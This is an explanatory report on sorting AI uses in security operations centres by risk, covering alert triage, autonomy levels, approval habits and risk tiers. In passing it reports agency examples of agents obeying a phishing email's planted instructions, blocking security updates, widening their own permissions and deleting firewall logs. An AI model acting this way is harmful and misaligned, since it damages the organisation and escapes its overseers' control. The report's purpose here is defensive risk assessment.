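# Sorting AI uses by risk in security operations, from retrieval tools to autonomous triage agents

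## What a security operations centre does and where AI enters it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations do all of this themselves, while others pay an outside firm to cover nights and weekends or to take the first look at whatever comes in. Most of the work starts with an alert, which is a notice from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. The first decision on an alert is triage, in which somebody either closes it as harmless or passes it on for deeper investigation. Software has helped with triage for years, but vendors have recently begun to sell AI systems that investigate alerts and reach the verdict themselves.

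### One alert, from rule to verdict

Suppose a finance employee's account signs in at two in the morning from a country where she has never worked. The sign-in service logs the time, account, network address and device. A copy of this log entry goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation, lets analysts search them and runs detection rules on them. One rule matches any successful sign-in from a country that is new to the account, so the SIEM raises an alert.

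Other alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which run on each laptop and server and record which programs start and what they connect to. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that asked SOC staff what triggers a response from their team. Endpoint alerts came first at 86%, followed by automated SIEM alerts at 78% and reports from users at 77%. Evidence that staff found while hunting for threats on their own initiative was at 63%. SOCs do look for attackers themselves, but they depend heavily on alerts and therefore on how each alert is handled.

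The sign-in alert now joins a queue, where a tier-1 analyst, the first line of the SOC, opens it. The alert alone settles very little, so the analyst looks for context: whether the employee passed the second sign-in check on her phone, whether the device is her usual one, and what the account did in the next few minutes. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes this stage as slow, manual correlation across several log sources. The paper's own experiment covered every log entry from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after it, which suggests how much an analyst may have to read for a single alert.

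The analyst then decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. Closing it ends work on the alert, usually for good. If the analyst escalates it, a more experienced colleague in tier 2 or tier 3 reconstructs what happened and may order containment, such as disabling the account. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that wrongly closing an alert lets an attack continue unseen, while a false escalation takes up the time of people who already have too little of it.

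### Why most alerts are harmless, and why many go unread

The employee was at a conference. The rule fired correctly because the sign-in did come from a new country, but the activity was legitimate. Tsegai and colleagues call such alerts "benign triggers", and analysts need local knowledge to resolve them. The people who write detection rules make them broad on purpose, since a narrow rule misses any attack that looks slightly different from the last one. Broad rules also produce a steady stream of correct matches on ordinary behaviour.

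The same researchers replayed four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through a working SIEM and examined a sample of the alerts. One rule, which fired on successful logins to a mail server, produced 433 alerts, none related to the attack. Another, which fired on the opening exchange of encrypted connections, produced 276, of which 3 were related to the attack. A SOC could switch off the first rule and lose nothing, at least in those four days. Switching off the second would silence 3 real alerts along with 273 harmless ones, and the rule itself provides no way to tell them apart. Overall, 1,022 of the 1,247 alerts were harmless, even though the logs were recorded around an attack. The attack-related share is far smaller on an ordinary day.

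Published counts of alerts per day vary widely, partly because organisations differ in size and partly because there is no agreed definition of a single alert. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, put the median organisation at roughly 100 a day. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gave a figure of upwards of 3,000. A Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by the vendor Crogl found an average of 4,330, according to CIO Dive, and Tsegai and colleagues mention tens of thousands at large scale.

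Estimates of the share of alerts that nobody investigates also vary widely. Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026) gives an average of 28%, rounded up to one-third in the title. Crogl's survey implies 63%. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*, a Dutch report on a survey by the vendor Vectra AI, also gives 63%. All three companies sell AI to address this problem and benefit from high figures, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. It is much safer to believe that a substantial share goes uninvestigated. Fuchs, writing for SANS, puts it at nearly half in many organisations.

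SOCs cope with the volume of alerts by rationing investigation. According to an article in The Hacker News (2026), based on data from the vendor Intezer, they automate most closures, investigate what looks critical and rely on severity labels for the rest. If nobody investigates low-severity alerts, nobody finds the attacks among them or learns that those labels were wrong. Some teams ration earlier, by turning off detection rules. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of respondents said their organisation had done this, or considered it, because it could not investigate the resulting alerts.

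### Playbooks, assistants and agents

The oldest kind of automation in triage is the scripted playbook, a fixed list of steps that runs when a certain type of alert arrives. SOCs often run playbooks on a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. For the sign-in alert, a playbook might look up the network address, check whether the account has administrator rights, close the alert if the address belongs to the company's own remote-access service and otherwise put it in the tier-1 queue. Playbooks are easy to test because they do the same thing every time. But a person has to think of each step in advance, so a playbook will not check for a conference unless someone has included that step. Much of the older machine learning in security shares this limit. These systems may be very good at scoring unusual behaviour or grouping related events, but Tsegai and colleagues note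 that they process evidence by a fixed procedure and do not fetch more when the evidence is insufficient.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Its simplest use in a SOC is as a retrieval assistant, a tool that finds, translates or summarises information for an analyst, who decides what to do with it. The analyst might paste in an obscure command from a laptop's log and ask what it does, or describe a search in plain English and get back a query in the SIEM's language. The model's answer can be wrong even when it reads well, but it changes nothing until the analyst acts on it.

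An agent puts the same sort of model in a loop with tools. The program around the model gives it the alert and a list of searches it may run. The model picks one, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next, until it produces a verdict. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, government guidance from May 2026, similarly distinguishes agentic AI, which plans, decides and acts towards a goal, from chat systems, which respond to individual prompts. According to a SANS Institute briefing on a product from the vendor Dropzone AI, the agent can investigate an unusual login by checking the employee's calendar for travel plans and messaging her on Slack or Microsoft Teams to ask whether it was her. With the conference in the calendar and a reply from the employee, a triage agent could close the sign-in alert without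 any analyst having seen it. Because the sequence of steps isn't written in advance, nobody can check it beforehand, and a second run on the same alert may take a different route.

Real products combine features of playbooks and agents. The workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built is about halfway between the two. It always begins with the same overview query. A language model then chooses up to four ready-made queries from a menu, may complete one database query of its own, and picks keywords for a text search. In a second call, the model summarises the findings. In a third, it classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or repeats the loop, which can run at most twice. Vendors have moved in the same direction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, Tim Leehealy of the vendor Strike48 argues that one agent with one long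 prompt cannot handle a whole triage process, and that the teams which succeed with autonomy break the work into narrow jobs and fixed steps. The word "agent" on a product page is therefore a poor guide to how much the model is free to choose.

### How far SOCs had adopted AI by late 2026

The SANS survey is the most useful starting point because its respondents work in SOCs and it distinguished using AI tools from making them part of a defined workflow. Of 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. Crowley interprets the 43% as analysts using tools individually, often with no organised way to validate the output. The survey also had vendor sponsors, including Horizon3.ai and, according to Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* page, Dataminr. The category "AI or machine-learning tools" is broad enough to include anomaly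 detectors that long predate language models, so the 79% figure does not measure the use of agents.

The figures on agent adoption come from companies that sell agents. Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, and 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. The increase may be real, given how fast vendors have added agents to existing products, but it could also partly reflect a different set of respondents or a looser definition of an agent. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November on a Dropzone AI survey, which found 39% using AI in full production and the same share using it for autonomous investigations. The survey also found that 55% of alerts were never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. It is unclear how many people Dropzone AI surveyed or how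 it chose them, so its figures can support the others but are weak evidence on their own.

| Who ran or paid for the survey | Respondents | AI use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS (sponsors include Horizon3.ai and Dataminr) | 444 | 79% use AI or machine learning; 36% in a defined workflow | Crowley |
| Prophet Security | 250 | 40% run AI in the SOC; 56% evaluating or piloting | Kohgadai |
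| Crogl | 649 | 62% have adopted some form of AI | CIO Dive |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 95% use agents or assistants to some degree; AI carries 17% of the workload | Techzine |
| Strike48 | 534 | 74% have deployed agents | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Dropzone AI | unclear | 39% in full production | Kelly |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. "To some degree" and "in full production" describe very different levels of AI use. Nearly all of Vectra AI's respondents had some AI, but it did about a sixth of the work. The results also depend on who answers. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in a survey of 500 security workers by the vendor Swimlane, 74% of leaders called their AI deployment extensive, against 49% of practitioners. Strike48 polled only leaders, so its 74% may well be at the high end. Adoption also does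 not always last. In Kohgadai's survey, 46% of teams that built their own AI tooling had scrapped or replaced it.

By late 2026, probably most security operations centres had some AI, and at least a large minority had agents investigating alerts. Far fewer let those agents act freely. In Strike48's survey, 30% of respondents allowed high or full autonomy.

### An invented SOC, in numbers

Real SOCs rarely publish their full workloads, so we use an invented SOC as an example. It receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20, or one in 500, are attack-related. An analyst needs 10 minutes to review an alert, and the staff have 50 analyst-hours a day for this work, roughly six full shifts.

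Reading all 10,000 alerts at 10 minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, more than thirty times the 50 hours the staff have. In 50 hours they can read 300 alerts, and the other 9,700 go unread.

If the analysts picked their 300 alerts at random, they would open on average 0.6 of the 20 attack-related alerts each day. In practice they start with the alerts that look severe, but sorting by severity would have to do about 17 times better than chance to get even half of the 20 into the 300. Doubling the staff would help little, because they would still read only 600 alerts, or 6% of the total.

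The invented SOC leaves 97% of its alerts unread, compared with between 28% and 63% in the surveys, and its daily volume is well above most of the survey averages. But its 10 minutes per alert is optimistic for a full investigation. Prophet Security's respondents reported an average of about 75 minutes, and at that pace 50 hours would cover only 40 alerts. The 10 minutes is better understood as a first look, after which the analyst closes or escalates the alert.

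How a triage agent should be judged also depends on whether staff would have read the alerts without it. For the 300 alerts they would have read, the agent should be compared with a trained analyst, and each attack it closes that an analyst would have escalated is a real loss. Nobody would have read the other 9,700, so any attack the agent escalates from them is a gain. If 20 of those unread alerts were attack-related and the agent wrongly closed 8, its error rate would look alarming next to a careful analyst's, but it would still have brought 12 attacks to somebody's attention that the SOC would otherwise have missed.

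## Levels of autonomy, and which part of the work is automated

Three in ten respondents to Strike48's survey said they allowed high or full autonomy, but they may have meant very different things by it. One SOC might let an agent close duplicate alerts overnight, while another lets it disable employees' accounts. An autonomy level describes how much a system does before a person must act. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, defines the level more strictly, by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. If a manager approves an alert-closing policy in March, that approval doesn't count as a new decision about an alert that arrives in June.

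A system's level of autonomy is also separate from its ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines allowed autonomy as what an organisation authorises a system to do, regardless of what it could technically do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly treat autonomy as a design decision. In their account, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a program that can only do calculations has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. In a SOC, moving to a better model therefore doesn't change an agent's level, but giving the agent's account permission to close tickets raises it.

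### Five levels for a SOC

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation. It gives each level a range on an autonomy scale, A, that runs from 0 (a person does everything) to 1 (the AI does everything).

| Level | A | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
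| 0 | about 0 | Nothing | Reads logs, blocks addresses and isolates machines by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and recommends steps | Makes every decision |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares a response and waits | Approves or rejects critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails or isolating machines | Supervises and handles exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Runs the whole response, including recovery | Audits decisions and sets policy |

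The paper describes the human as in control at Level 1, "on the loop" at Levels 2 and 3, and "out of the loop" at Level 4. These labels are a little loose. Most people would say a Level 2 system has a human in the loop, because it waits for approval, and the paper's heading for Level 3 uses "human-in-the-loop" although analysts only supervise at that level. Describing what the person does is clearer: they approve actions in advance at Level 2, supervise at Level 3, and audit actions afterward at Level 4.

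The framework also rates the trust a task requires before a SOC delegates it as high, medium or low, but doesn't define these levels numerically. Blocking a network address known to be malicious needs high trust, at an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0. Sorting phishing emails with human review needs medium trust, at 0.4 to 0.7. For investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, trust is low and autonomy stays between 0.1 and 0.3. A SOC therefore can't use these trust levels to determine whether its own agent has reached the one a task requires.

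### The formula, with numbers

Mohsin and colleagues do offer a formula for autonomy:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on complexity and risk. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of the AI's explainability, past performance and certainty.

The sign-in alert for the finance employee at the conference can serve as an example, though all the inputs are invented because the paper provides no method for measuring them. If the agent scores 0.7 for explanation, 0.6 for past performance and 0.5 for certainty, equal weights give a T of 0.6. If closing the alert has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.6, and both λ weights are 0.5, the first bracket is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Multiplying by 1 − T, which is 0.4, gives 0.22, so A is 0.78 and H is 0.22. That is Level 3,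 so the agent may close the alert under supervision.

If the account belongs to an administrator and the risk rises to 0.9, the bracket becomes 0.70 and A falls only to 0.72, which is still Level 3. Whenever the two weights add up to 1, the first bracket can't exceed 1, so A can't fall below T. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 would therefore qualify for Level 4 on every task, including shutting down the company's main servers. Yet the same paper says people must keep control of critical decisions such as containment across the whole enterprise.

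The formula also has trouble with simple, low-risk tasks. When complexity and risk are both 0.1, an agent with a trust of 0 gets an A of 0.9, although the paper calls for high trust before anyone automates even a simple block. And because the paper doesn't require the λ weights to add up to 1, setting both to 1 can push A below zero. The formula reasonably summarizes whether each factor should raise or lower autonomy, but a SOC should not set permissions with it. It would at least need a fixed limit on autonomy for dangerous actions that no amount of trust could raise.

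### What the port exercises tested

The evidence for the framework comes from war games on a simulated network of 55 virtual machines, modelled on a maritime port. Attackers targeted depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and an autonomous train. The defenders used CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, to sort alerts, retrieve logs and propose responses. Analysts checked all its work at first, and it gained more freedom as they came to trust it.

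Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations took one hour instead of three, and the average response time dropped from 8 hours to 90 minutes. CyberAlly sometimes made blocks by mistake, which analysts had to reverse. It was also trained on data from the same series of exercises, so it may well do worse on an unfamiliar network.

Even if accurate, these results show only that an assistant helped a team in a simulation. They don't test the levels, because nobody compared outcomes for the same attack at two levels. The paper reports no calculated value of A for any task and no miss rate, which is the share of attack-related alerts that a person or an automated system wrongly closed. It describes misclassifications as rare but gives no count.

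The paper describes CyberAlly as mainly a Level 2 system, which needs approval for major actions such as isolating a server. But the workflow sent alerts to analysts for joint review only if CyberAlly classified them as suspicious or critical. It archived those classified as benign, so an alert could be closed without anyone looking at it. Whether that is Level 2 depends on whether closing an alert counts as a major action.

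### Four stages of the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It divides work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. Each of these four stages can be automated to a different degree, so a description of a system should give the level of automation for each one.

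| Stage | SOC task | With a retrieval assistant | With a triage agent that closes alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Log search | AI, when the analyst asks | AI |
| Analysing | Summary | AI drafts, analyst checks | AI |
| Choosing | Verdict | Analyst | AI |
| Acting | Containment | Analyst | Analyst |

For the sign-in alert, gathering means fetching the employee's recent sign-ins and the record of her device. Analysing means summarising them to show that the device is familiar and the location is new. The last two stages are reaching a verdict and, if necessary, disabling her account.

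The two systems in the table differ at every stage except the last, but the verdict stage matters most. An agent can become much better at gathering information without issuing the verdict itself. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* makes this point about an investigator with read-only access, which becomes more capable when it chooses its own searches but gains no authority to change anything.

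Closing an alert is hard to place in the model. Once the agent has chosen a verdict, the only action left is to change the status of a ticket. That change stops anyone from investigating the alert, even though it looks minor compared with disabling an account. A manager who hears that "the AI takes no action without approval" should ask whether closing an alert counts as an action.

### A consultancy's scale

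Companies that sell security services have their own scales. Security Risk Advisors, which helps clients plan and build SOC automation and also offers to run it for them, published one in *AI Automation Levels in Security Operations* (2026). Level 0 is manual work and Level 1 is scripted playbooks. At Level 2, AI analyses alerts and advises the analyst. At Level 3, it closes false positives on its own, while people handle any response. At Level 4, it can also carry out containment and other fixes once a person approves them. At Level 5, it investigates, acts and closes cases alone within a defined scope.

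The numbers don't match those of Mohsin and colleagues:

| What the AI may do | Mohsin and colleagues | SRA |
|---|---|---|
| Advise an analyst | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Close false positives without prior review | Levels 2–3 | Level 3 |
| Contain an attack after approval | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Contain an attack alone | Levels 3–4 | Level 5 |

"Level 4" therefore means that a person approves each response on one scale and that nobody does on the other. Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role, and the user is also an approver at their fourth level.

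SRA orders its levels by what the AI can affect, and human involvement doesn't fall steadily from one level to the next. At Level 3 an alert can close without human review, but at Level 4 a person has to approve containment. SRA describes the step to Level 4 as often the most anxious one for security teams, because the AI can now disrupt users and systems. That is understandable, since people notice when a tool locks them out. But a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed for months, and it is far from obvious that this is the safer error.

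SRA bases the scale on experience and presents no data to support the order of its steps. The firm stands to gain if clients want to move up the scale, although it advises them to set their own maximum level and to use different levels for different alerts. Its example six-month target is for 30% of alerts to reach Level 3. In the invented SOC, an agent could then close 3,000 alerts a day alone, ten times as many as the analysts can read.

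### Same level, different stakes

Suppose the invented SOC lets an agent close two kinds of alert without asking anyone. One is an exact duplicate of an earlier alert, triggered by the same log entry. The other is a suspicious sign-in to an administrator's account. The agent has the same autonomy in both cases because its verdict takes effect without a new human decision.

If the agent handles the duplicate correctly, the original alert stays in the queue, so the SOC loses nothing. A simple program can confirm the match by comparing the two entries. If the agent wrongly closes the administrator sign-in, an attacker may keep control of an account that can create other accounts and switch off logging. An analyst can reopen either ticket with a click, but by then the attacker may have had access for hours.

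*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and what undoing it would take in practice. A manager's authorisation doesn't make the step easier to undo. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, likewise sets out five autonomy levels and, separately, five criteria for decisions about them: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. A SOC needs criteria like these, or risk tiers like those in the next section, before it can choose a level sensibly.

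### An approval in three seconds

Suppose the SOC requires an analyst to approve every verdict, and the analyst clicks "approve" after three seconds each time. This formally counts as approval before action, but the agent is in practice making the decisions, because three seconds is hardly enough to read the summary, let alone check a log.

Nominal autonomy is what the policy or product settings specify, while actual autonomy is how much goes ahead without anyone's judgement. The two can differ widely, as in the invented SOC. At three seconds each, its staff could approve all 10,000 verdicts in about 8 hours and 20 minutes, a sixth of their 50 hours, and the records would show human approval for every alert. Even if they used the full 50 hours, they would average only 18 seconds per alert, while a proper first look takes 10 minutes.

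The best available figures on approval habits come from programmers. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. It also reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any requests about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Two people using the same product can therefore give it different amounts of autonomy, and an attentive user on an automatic setting may provide more oversight than someone who approves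 prompts without checking them.

It is unclear how well this carries over to a SOC, where an analyst with a long queue has less chance to watch any one investigation. Making analysts take longer to approve would only partly help. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. A later section discusses why reviewers agree so readily. A SOC can at least record how long each approval takes and whether the analyst opened the evidence.

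### Using a level without relying on it

Researchers who study automation have doubts about levels in general. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* covers a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, which notes the criticism that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. That caution also applies to the four-stage model, which is a good way to describe who does what but does not predict how well the analysts will do their part.

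A manager can use an agent's level of autonomy to tell which decisions will happen without staff, and so roughly how much reading time the agent could save and which permissions its account needs. The manager has to measure separately how often the agent is wrong, how much harm its errors do, and whether approvers actually review what they approve.

It would be better to record permissions separately for each type of alert and each stage of the work. For new-country sign-ins to ordinary accounts, the example SOC might let the agent search the logs and the employee's calendar, summarise the findings and close the alert if everything fits, but require an analyst's approval before it disables an account. For administrator accounts, the same agent would search and summarise, and an analyst would give the verdict. Each entry would also name the person who is responsible for wrongly closed alerts.

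## What makes one AI use riskier than another

A SOC that records permissions for each type of alert and each stage of the work will soon have a long list, and it needs a way to decide which entries call for caution. Each entry is a use, meaning one task that an AI does with particular data, permissions and effects. In the invented SOC, a single product might run log searches when an analyst asks, close new-country sign-in alerts overnight and disable accounts that look stolen. Those are three uses, even though the same language model does them all.

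If the SOC rated this whole product by its most dangerous feature, it would ban a harmless log search, and if it went by the most common use, it would give the account lockouts too little scrutiny. Sorting by model is no better. A stronger model will probably make fewer mistakes, but when it disables the wrong account, the employee still can't work.

### What six cyber agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with CISA and the NSA in the US and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is for any organisation that runs agents, not just SOCs.

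The agencies' most useful advice for sorting AI uses is to classify agent actions "by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility" and choose safeguards accordingly. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs a person's approval. Otherwise an agent could in effect widen its own permissions by judging an action to be minor.

The agencies also group agents' risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs. Design and configuration risks include an agent that checks its permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the result after it is out of date. Behaviour risks cover agents that follow an outsider's instructions or pursue a goal in an unwanted way, such as blocking security updates because updates cause reboots. Structural risks arise when one component's error spreads through connected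 agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can determine which component made a decision or why.

These categories describe how an agent can fail, but they don't rank uses by risk, since even a simple log search could fail in several of these ways at once. One of the agencies' examples shows why an agent's permissions matter more than its intended purpose. An organisation gives a patching agent broad write access to its files. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, so a tool meant for patching can also destroy evidence.

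ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't define low risk, set a scale for impact or explain how to combine the three criteria. Taken literally, the advice would rule out nearly every triage agent on the market, because a triage agent in a SOC may read sensitive data such as sign-in records, staff email and calendars.

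A strict reading doesn't fit well with the rest of the document, though. The agencies also recommend requiring both human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents were never involved in such actions. They conclude by telling organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that some will go further. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it asked only that agents not receive broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The advice is probably that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and have to justify anything beyond them.

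The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. If a person switches off a useless detection rule, such as the mail-server one in Tsegai and colleagues' replay, the SOC doesn't need an agent to close that rule's alerts.

### A NIST draft that ranks goals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It proposes priorities for the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of what a security programme should achieve. Each outcome gets a priority of 1, 2 or 3 for securing AI systems, another for using AI for defence and a third for resisting attacks that use AI. These priorities are easy to mistake for risk tiers, but they apply to security outcomes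 rather than to AI uses.

Megas and colleagues give each outcome a priority, with 1 marking those an organisation should work on early. These priorities don't measure how risky it is to use AI for an outcome. Under AI for defence, triaging and validating incident reports gets a 1 and monitoring what staff do on their computers gets a 3, though few employees would consider AI monitoring the less sensitive use. Megas and colleagues describe setting the priorities as a subjective exercise and expect organisations to adjust them.

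The draft does contain some advice about individual uses. Before an AI changes the network, it calls for either human approval or a policy-based check, in which a program compares the proposed change with fixed rules. This is looser than the six agencies' advice, which requires a person's approval before any high-impact action. The draft also calls for people to check an AI's estimate of how far an attack has spread. But its entries on detection and response list alert summaries, triage and suggested containment steps as opportunities without separating a suggested verdict from one that takes effect, which is the most important distinction for a SOC.

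Details may still change. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's project page gives the status as reviewing comments.

### Six questions a SOC can answer

The joint guidance's three criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility are sensible, but a SOC that has never run an agent can't put a number on likelihood. It can use the product's settings and its own procedures to answer simpler questions. Impact depends on what the AI can read, what it can change and how many cases one fault affects. Likelihood depends partly on whether someone reviews the output before it takes effect and whether an attacker can write content that the AI reads. Reversibility depends on whether the SOC can undo the effect.

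The table below lists possible answers to each question and the risk tier each answer indicates. A dash means the question can't put a use in the top tier by itself.

| Question | Low | Moderate | High | Reserved for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Security logs | Staff email, chat or calendars | Passwords or access keys | – |
| What can it change on its own? | Nothing | Labels, duplicates or the order of a queue | Whether an alert gets a look; someone's machine or account | Evidence or detection rules |
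| Does anyone look first? | Yes, at the evidence | Yes, but only at the AI's version; or a fixed program checks each result | No | – |
| Can the SOC undo the effect? | Nothing to undo | Yes, before it does harm | Yes, but not the harm done meanwhile | No, or only with help from people it may have locked out |
| Can an attacker write its input? | No | Yes, but a person or a fixed check comes before any effect | Yes, and the effect follows directly | – |
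| How many cases does one fault touch? | One | A batch that staff can list and recheck | Every alert of a type, with a record of each | Every future alert of a type, with no record |

**Reading.** An AI that changes nothing can still expose data. One of the agencies' examples of excessive permission is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's. A triage agent checking whether the finance employee was at a conference could easily have the same problem. It needs only a few days of one person's calendar, but the simplest way to connect it may be to grant access to every calendar in the company.

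An AI use is riskier when it can change something. ASD's ACSC and its partners list system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records as actions where errors can do serious harm. Their list omits closing an alert, which belongs there because it ends any investigation. Sending a message also counts as a change. If an intruder controls a finance employee's account, an agent that asks her on Slack whether she signed in reveals that the SOC is watching, and the intruder can falsely confirm the sign-in.

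Having a person review an AI's output before it is used reduces risk only if the reviewer sees enough to disagree. An analyst who reads log search results sees the log entries, but one who reads an AI's summary can't see what it left out. Review also takes time, so an approval given after three seconds should count as no review.

The SOC should ask whether it would notice and reverse an AI's error before the error caused harm. Reopening a wrongly closed ticket, for example, doesn't undo what an intruder did while it was closed.

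**Attacker-written input.** Attackers write much of what a SOC reads, including email text, file names and the commands they run. The agencies describe a phishing email that tells the agent monitoring the mailbox to download malware. A later section explains how such attacks work. Sorting a use by risk only requires knowing whether an outsider's words reach the model and what can happen next without a person's involvement.

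**Number of cases.** An analyst who wrongly believes that all conference sign-ins are harmless makes that mistake only on the few alerts she opens, while an agent with the same error may repeat it on every such alert. The agent's error may also be intermittent because, as the agencies point out, the same model can act differently on identical requests. An intermittent fault affects fewer alerts but is harder to find.

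### Why the worst answer should set the tier

The joint guidance doesn't specify how a SOC should combine its six answers into one tier. The safest simple rule is to assign the whole use the tier of its worst answer.

Averaging the scores to get an overall risk level can hide a serious risk, because low scores offset high ones even when they don't reduce the harm. Suppose low counts as 1, moderate as 2, high as 3 and reserved as 4, and that the SOC wants an AI to delete the logs of one retired server each week. The AI reads only those logs (1), destroys evidence (4), acts without anyone checking first (3) and can't undo the deletion (4). No attacker writes its list of retired servers (1), and one fault affects one server (1). The total is 14 and the average is 2.3, which rounds to moderate. But if an intruder first got in through that server, the AI has destroyed the record of how the attack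 began.

Mohsin and colleagues' autonomy formula has a similar weakness, because enough trust in the AI can offset any amount of risk. An average also encourages people to fix the wrong thing. For example, a SOC could lower the score of a dangerous use by restricting what the AI reads, even though the danger comes from something else.

There is a reasonable case for averaging the answers, or for another score that uses all of them. Risk managers commonly multiply the harm an event would do by its probability, but a rule based on the worst answer ignores probability once any answer is high. It also puts a use with one high answer in the same tier as a use with five. If the rule labels nearly everything high, staff will soon disregard the label.

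The first objection is strong where a SOC has good measurements. If it knows how often an agent wrongly closes alerts and how much harm those errors do, it should use those figures to decide whether to use the agent. But it rarely has them when it sets the agent's first permissions. Attackers also make past error rates less reliable because, unlike accidents, they look for a weak point and exploit it repeatedly.

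The second objection is easier to handle. The SOC can keep all six answers next to the tier and deal first with the uses that have several bad ones. If every use ends up in a high tier, the remedy is usually to change the part of each use that got the worst answer. For example, an AI that only proposes a lockout belongs in a lower tier than one that carries it out, because a proposal changes nothing by itself.

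The rule still requires judgement. Whoever writes the table decides what counts as "high", and two sensible SOCs could set that threshold differently. But the rule makes them argue about the threshold before they see how a favourite product scores.

### Ten uses, sorted

The four tiers used here combine the agencies' three criteria with the effects a SOC can expect from errors. No agency or standards body has published these tiers. In the low tier, an error mostly wastes an analyst's time. In the moderate tier, it can mislead staff, but they have a fair chance of catching it. In the high tier, it can let an attack continue or stop someone working before anyone intervenes. In the reserved tier, an error could be permanent or remove the means of discovering it, so a person makes the decision, though an AI may still gather evidence for that person.

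| Use | What the AI does in this version | What sets the tier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | Turns a request into a search and shows the log entries | No answer above low | Low |
| Query writing | Drafts a query that the analyst reads and runs | No answer above low | Low |
| Incident summary | Condenses a case for a colleague | The reader sees only the AI's version | Moderate |
| Phishing triage | Orders reported emails; an analyst reads every one | Attackers write the emails | Moderate |
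| Duplicate closing | Closes exact copies after a program confirms the match; the original stays open | No person looks at each copy first | Moderate |
| General alert closing | Reaches a verdict and closes the alert alone | An attack can continue unseen | High |
| Laptop isolation | Cuts an employee's laptop off the network alone | It stops someone working before anyone looks | High |
| Rule suppression | Switches off a detection rule | Future alerts leave no record | Reserved |
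| Administrator lockout | Disables an administrator's account | It may lock out the people who could undo it | Reserved |
| Log deletion | Deletes stored logs | Nobody can recover the evidence | Reserved |

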